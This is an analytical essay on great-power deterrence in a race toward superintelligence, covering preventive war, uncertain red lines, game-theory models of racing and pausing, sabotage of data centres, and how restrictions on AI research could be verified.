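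A wide range of possible dates can also lead a state to strike earlier. Suppose a state will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of acting too late. In the worked example, even perfect spying leaves a range of 7.5 to 19.5 months from now. If the rival is equally likely to make the jump at any time in that range, the state has to act by month 8.7. If the range were 12.5 to 14.5 months, it could wait until month 12.7. Both ranges have the same midpoint, 13.5 months, so the extra uncertainty alone gives the state four fewer months to negotiate.

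The fear that the other side will strike first adds less danger than Arnold suggests, at least between nuclear powers. Striking first protects a state only if it destroys the rival's ability to retaliate, and bombing data centres leaves the rival's missiles untouched. Mazarr points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after any first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose making the AI industry resilient enough that an attacker would gain little.

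### War when power may shift

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why reasonable governments might fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each knows more about its own strength than the other does and has reason to bluff, or because a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.

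Better information about a rival's AI would make bluffing harder, but it would not stop a state from breaking its promises. The leading state could pledge never to use superintelligence against its rival, but the rival could not enforce the pledge once the leading state had superintelligence. Knowing exactly when its rival would overtake it might therefore lead a state to attack before that happened.

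Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro put more weight on ignorance in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm. In their model, if others can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters it, and the state neither arms nor is attacked. If the decision is hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal it only once it is done. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

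Their model supports both Arnold's fear of poor observation and the hope that good observation would make MAIM work. But it fits AI imperfectly. Companies build frontier models to sell them, so a rival that sees the investment cannot tell from it whether a state is seeking dominance. A country would also lose far more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up a single weapons programme, so the threat of attack is less likely to stop it.

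In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined when AI could lead to a preventive war. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found an attack more likely if a state already had AGI and wanted to preserve its monopoly than if it wanted to stop a rival from gaining one, possibly because a state with AGI no longer has to guess what the technology can do. The newsletter Import AI summed up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

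According to RAND's abstract *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They think states would be most willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, so clear evidence of one could be more dangerous than doubt.

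*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Adviser. The exercises are a small test of how beliefs affect decisions. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and those who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. People in an exercise do not bear the consequences of war, so their willingness to escalate may be a poor guide to a real government's.

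### How an unknown line can restrain a rival

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument that uncertainty can strengthen deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Even if a government cannot convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, it can credibly create a situation in which war might break out through accident, panic or a local commander's decision. Its opponent then has to treat each further step as a risk.

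Suppose a rival gains 3 units from each monthly step in a race but loses 100 if its progress provokes sabotage. If it knows that sabotage will come at the twelfth step, it can safely take 11. If sabotage is equally likely to come at any of the next 20 steps, the next step carries a 5 per cent risk, or an expected loss of 5 units, which is more than the 3 it would gain, so the rival does better to stop at once.

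This works only if the uncertainty is limited. If the line could be at any of the next 50 steps, the first step carries an expected loss of only 2, and the rival takes it. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, but the rival would still take about 16 before stopping. The chance of provoking an attack somewhere in those 16 steps is 32 per cent.

Chance can also trigger the response when nobody has crossed a line. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes many occasions when American or Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack. A state that relies on risk to deter its rival must also survive such errors.

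### Experiments with a hidden threshold

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave near an unknown threshold. Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose a group target and make pledges, but neither was binding.

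In one version, players knew the threshold was 150 chips. In another, they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which could range from €10 to €20.

Groups that knew the threshold mostly reached it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable. Players still proposed collective targets but did not contribute enough to meet them.

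The payoffs explain the difference. If a group is exactly at a known threshold of 150, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The chip costs its buyer €1 but is worth only €0.20 to them, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, but each would rather someone else bought it.

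In a second study, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of uncertainty. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but hardly ever when it was wide. With the payoffs above, an individual no longer gains by buying the last chip once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

The experiments are most relevant to the danger of losing control of AI, which would hurt every country and might begin at an unknown level of capability. Each state could reason that one more advance would probably be safe, and together they could cross the threshold even though all of them sincerely supported a common limit. Schelling's example with 50 steps fails for the same reason.

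Three differences limit the comparison with AI:

- Every student wanted the group to avoid the threshold. A state that expects to control its superintelligence may want to cross it.
- The students could lose only €15. With a loss of €150, one chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with the wide range, and contributing would have made sense. A loss as large as human extinction could sustain restraint despite great uncertainty, if governments believed in it.
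- The United States and China can watch each other and respond over months or years, whereas the students made a single contribution. This helps if each can verify the other's restraint, which is hard to do with research.

### Whether rivals race harder when they can see each other

Knowing a rival's position can also make a race less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build a powerful AI and each decide how far to slow down for safety. A disaster is more likely if the winner has been less careful. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut precautions, because a little extra speed may decide the race.

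*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this model and later work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager for the finding that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level. Knowledge should therefore do the most harm when it reveals a close race. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful.

Roussel and colleagues use their own model to examine when two states would pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe harms both states equally. The figures below follow from their formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, and show the level of harm at which pausing becomes the better choice.

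| Technological uncertainty | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

More uncertainty makes pausing attractive even when a catastrophe would do less harm. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, it makes luck matter more in the race, so going faster by cutting precautions raises the chance of winning by less.

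Not knowing the rival's position is a different kind of ignorance, and they only conjecture that it would help. Their formulas support this in at least one case. In that case, technological uncertainty is at the low level, a catastrophe is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If both know who is ahead, the laggard has little to lose and races even if the leader pauses. If each thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the laggard, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

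Rivals today are unlikely to be that ignorant. Tests of released models show that American developers lead, and people in China's industry have acknowledged it. A rival that knows it is behind has the strongest temptation to gamble.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, a state that waits does not escape catastrophe, because its rival may deploy an unsafe AI instead. The risk appears on both sides of the comparison between leading and following, and cancels out. For a race in which the winner takes everything:

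prize at which racing starts = cost of deployment ÷ chance that the AI is safe

prize needed to justify the risk = (cost of deployment + chance that the AI is unsafe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance that the AI is safe

If deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs 200, racing starts at a prize of 12.5 but makes sense in its own right only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the race becomes more irrational without slowing down.

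Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about what waiting achieves. Fear of catastrophe can hold states back if both can pause and make the technology safer, but not if one state's restraint only leaves the decision to an equally reckless rival. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds, by Tan's account, that safe development can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. But that model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, then shows that adding risks that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

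Tan's model also suggests that the value of monitoring changes during a race. Early on, reliable evidence that the laggard cannot deploy for a long time lets the leader concentrate on safety. Near the end, evidence that the leader is about to deploy may push the laggard to release an unsafe system first. Tan proposes sharing the prize to reduce this pressure. None of these models measures the real losses or probabilities, so they show how incentives could work but not how likely a war or a pause is.

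### When better information calms a rivalry

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity is more dangerous than capability. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects a similar danger in the period before AGI. She would shorten that period by developing AGI quickly and openly enough for governments to follow one another's test results and computing capacity. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions. But Kreps accepts that a state may suffer if it discloses its progress and its rival does not. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is also dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

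Knowing how close a rival is to a jump in AI capability reassures a state only if the facts are reassuring. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt improvement in AI. If improvement is gradual, a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, and learning this should calm it. If improvement is abrupt, learning the truth gives that state a reason to attack. Mazarr expects AI's effects to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might not give it enough time.

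The effect also depends on how suspicious the state is to begin with. Better information prevents attacks by a government that is already frightened enough to strike, but it can cause attacks by one that is not. Suppose a strike is worthwhile once the chance of the rival overtaking the state passes 20 per cent, as in the table's second row without retaliation. A government that puts the chance at 15 per cent does not strike, but with perfect information it would discover a real threat in 15 out of 100 such cases and strike in those. A government that puts the chance at 25 per cent strikes in all 100 cases without further information, but would strike in only 25 with perfect information.

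An open attack on a nuclear power requires far more certainty than most governments have, so doubt probably helps to prevent one. Better information makes no difference if the attack would fail or bring ruinous retaliation anyway. But doubt makes covert sabotage more likely if a government considers it worthwhile at even a 5 per cent chance that its rival will overtake it. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance would then sabotage every time, and better information could stop nine out of ten of those attacks by showing that the rival was not about to overtake it.

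## Setting a threat when the threshold is unknown

A state may never learn where a capability jump begins, but it can choose what would trigger its threat. It could draw its red line at the start of an intelligence recursion, leave the line vague, draw it much earlier at something visible such as a large data centre, or threaten a rival that refuses inspection. These options differ in how much warning they require and in which mistakes would do the most harm.

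### Seven conditions for a working threat

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes the state is willing to do so.
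6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis tests these conditions against a line that Hendrycks suggested, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research".

A rival could become dangerous without fully automating its research. If people still did a twentieth of the work at their old pace, and AI did the rest in almost no time, research would move nearly 20 times as fast. That is about twice the speed-up in the more modest example of a recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues give. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney give the same warning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

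The line is also hard to monitor. A recursion can begin on chips already in use, without changing how the building looks from above. Abecassis adds that a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can extend a model's abilities after testers examine it. Even METR's evaluators, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, were still unsure whether the company had crossed a line based on speed.

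The line is easier to communicate, since "no AI research without people" fits in one sentence. But the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as a person taking part in the research. A company could pay someone to approve or reject each experiment its AI proposed, and that person might never reject one.

### A late line at fully automated research

Abecassis worried that a recursion could be too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state would have time to enforce a ban on recursion, because most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

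That range includes cases in which the state would be too late. In the earlier takeoff example, the rival reached the threshold after nine months in a fairly fast case and five in the fastest. Suppose the state needs four months to become confident that a recursion has begun and two more to prepare an attack. It would have three months to spare in the first case but would be a month late in the second. Missing a warning would be disastrous because the state has no later line to fall back on. False alarms should be rarer than with an earlier line, but the state would have little time to try mild measures before severe ones.

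The main advantage of this line is that it forbids little. A country that avoids recursion can still sell AI services and build better models with human researchers, and it would put all of that at risk by cheating. This addresses an objection from Rehman and colleagues, who argued that halting AI development would hurt a country about as much as being sabotaged by a rival, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a rival that ignores it. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and doing so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

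The rival also has to believe that sabotage would work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, according to Abecassis. If someone tampers with a training run, the developer can return to an earlier saved version. In the crisis exercises Abecassis had seen by April 2025, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A delay that long could be enough for a state only slightly behind, but a state further behind would have to attack repeatedly.

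### A deliberately vague line

If nobody knows where the threshold is, a state might prefer not to name one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with cyber deterrence. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat against "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

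The comparison is weaker than it looks. A government that blacks out American cities knows that it is attacking, and its victim would soon know too. The only doubt is how large an attack would bring a nuclear response. But a company training its next model may not know whether it is doing anything a foreign government objects to. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that the threat works, because rivals may have held back for other reasons.

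The nuclear threat may undermine MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which also allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China sabotaged an American AI project with a cyberattack, it might risk that response. The policy that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague threats work could therefore deter the attacks their own proposal relies on.

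Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to make the red line clearer. They think that if talks fail, a country can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which can hide many cyberattacks. But a developer that blames an attack on its own faulty chips won't learn from it where another country's red line is.

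Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that for deterrence to work without escalation, the main governments must already believe that pushing ahead with AI carries a serious risk of sabotage or war. A government that did not believe this could cross the threshold without realising what would follow.

A state that sets a vague line can act before it is certain, but it must leave time for each measure to work. If it waits a month for the rival to respond to covert sabotage and another month after open cyberattacks, it needs at least two months before it considers missiles. A false alarm at the covert stage may do little harm, but a rival that detects the sabotage cannot tell which of its projects provoked it, so it does not know how to avoid the next attack. Missed warnings are a greater danger, because officials can always argue that the latest advance was not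 quite enough to justify a response.

### An early line at something visible

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than research, and construction takes long enough to give them warning. A state that objected in late 2026 to DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt site, for example, would have about a year to act before any of it was running.

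*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If an owner is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it has 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better, since these estimates rely on public research.

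The surveyed agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach those limits if its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden site with 10,000 chips | Hidden site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 days | 3.4 days |
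| 10^27 FLOP | 9.3 years | 11 months |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to enforce, but it permits much more capable models and would become harder to enforce as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today. After two years, the smaller hidden site could train one in 14 months if methods had improved eightfold over the whole period, or in 34 days if they had improved tenfold each year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress only for a while, because better algorithms, better chips and ways of training across several sites should eventually make large data centres unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier.

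Both countries already have sites with far more than 10,000 chips. A line at that level would therefore require the rival to give up capacity it already has, which is usually harder to achieve than stopping it from building more. The objection from Rehman and colleagues also applies fully here, because a country that closes its large data centres loses much of what an attack would have destroyed. Abecassis accepts that an early line would delay other benefits of advanced AI. Wildeford and Delaney add that people regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, so the rival may doubt that the state would carry out its threat.

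Most large data centres serve ordinary customers, so an attack on one would usually destroy something harmless. But a state that overlooks a new data centre has not yet missed a capability jump, and may still have months or years to find the site. It has to find hidden sites before better methods make small ones dangerous, though it does not need a precise forecast of the rival's next model.

### A threat used to obtain inspection

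Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already monitor the red line, and it would gain that ability only after the threat had worked. The state could instead threaten harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

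Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with the spies and cyberattack capabilities states already have, then grow into formal verification. Governments will not rush to open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one. Inspection could then let states enforce earlier red lines with more room for error.

This reply is partly convincing. A state can see large data centres without its rival's help, so it could set its red line at a refusal to let inspectors into them. A refusal is easy to recognise and describe. But the rival could admit inspectors to its known sites and run a recursion at a hidden one, becoming dangerous without crossing the line.

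A country may also refuse inspections for innocent reasons, since inspectors could learn trade secrets or where to aim missiles. Attacking such a country would mean risking war over a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the site was complying. The opposite error, a missed warning, would occur if clean reports from known sites reassured everyone while a hidden project went unnoticed.

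This design probably needs the most warning of the four, because governments must negotiate access and build the tools. If inspections took a year to arrange, they would start too late in more than a third of the range that remained in the worked example even with perfect spying.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite course for the leading country, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and deliberately makes their progress hard to judge. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

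### What inspectors could and could not find

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to gain confidence that a country is keeping to limits on AI research. The table combines some of them with methods that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

| Question | Proposed check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at a declared site? | Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Undeclared sites |
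| Are the chips training a new model? | Power and network measurements, rerunning declared work | Some methods still need substantial development |
| Is AI doing forbidden research? | Automated screening of what models read and write | Users or models may disguise the work |
| How capable is a model? | Tests by outsiders | Tests cannot prove that an ability is absent |
| Is there a secret project? | Whistleblowers, spies, interviews, surprise inspections | A small project leaves few traces |

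Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that satellites could easily find undeclared data centres, but Scher considers secret ones the hardest problem. The draft agreement that his paper builds on would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which is 1/625 the size of the sites satellites can reliably find.

For detecting covert projects, Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and traditional intelligence. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But informants have to know about the project, and fewer people may know once AI can do the research. Until then, a secret project needs chips and skilled people, of whom there are perhaps only tens of thousands in the world. Afterwards, it needs only chips. A state that had set its threshold at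 recursion would therefore lose many potential informants at about the time its rival reached it.

Inspectors might still catch some cheats indirectly. A team that developed a new method at a small hidden site would probably want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could spot undeclared methods by reviewing the training code. They could also look for capability gains that declared chips and research do not explain, although Scher regards such gains only as a reason to investigate further.

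Nuclear inspectors have had firmer evidence than outsiders have when judging an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Biological weapons may be a closer precedent. The treaty banning them still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the relevant research also has peaceful uses and private companies do some of it.

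### Whether Washington or Beijing has drawn a line

By October 2026, the press had not widely reported any official American or Chinese red line on AI development, though either government could have stated one privately or with little publicity. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for that September's meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) describes the summit as ending on 25 September with warm words and a two-month extension of the trade truce.

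Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, made a more explicit proposal in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*. He urged Washington to plan for possible strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the report as a call to begin preparing drills. Stokes admits that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

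A Chinese news item, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), reports that Stokes also wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence a strike would require. In its headline, an AI expert attributes talk of attacking Chinese data centers to American anxiety. Stokes's proposal is not government policy, but officials in Beijing may wonder how many people in Washington agree with it. It also sets the threshold at AGI, a term that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague to deter anyone.

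Governments could also mistake an AI incident for an attack, regardless of where the threshold is. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in an American–Chinese dialogue want both governments to prepare for such incidents. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.
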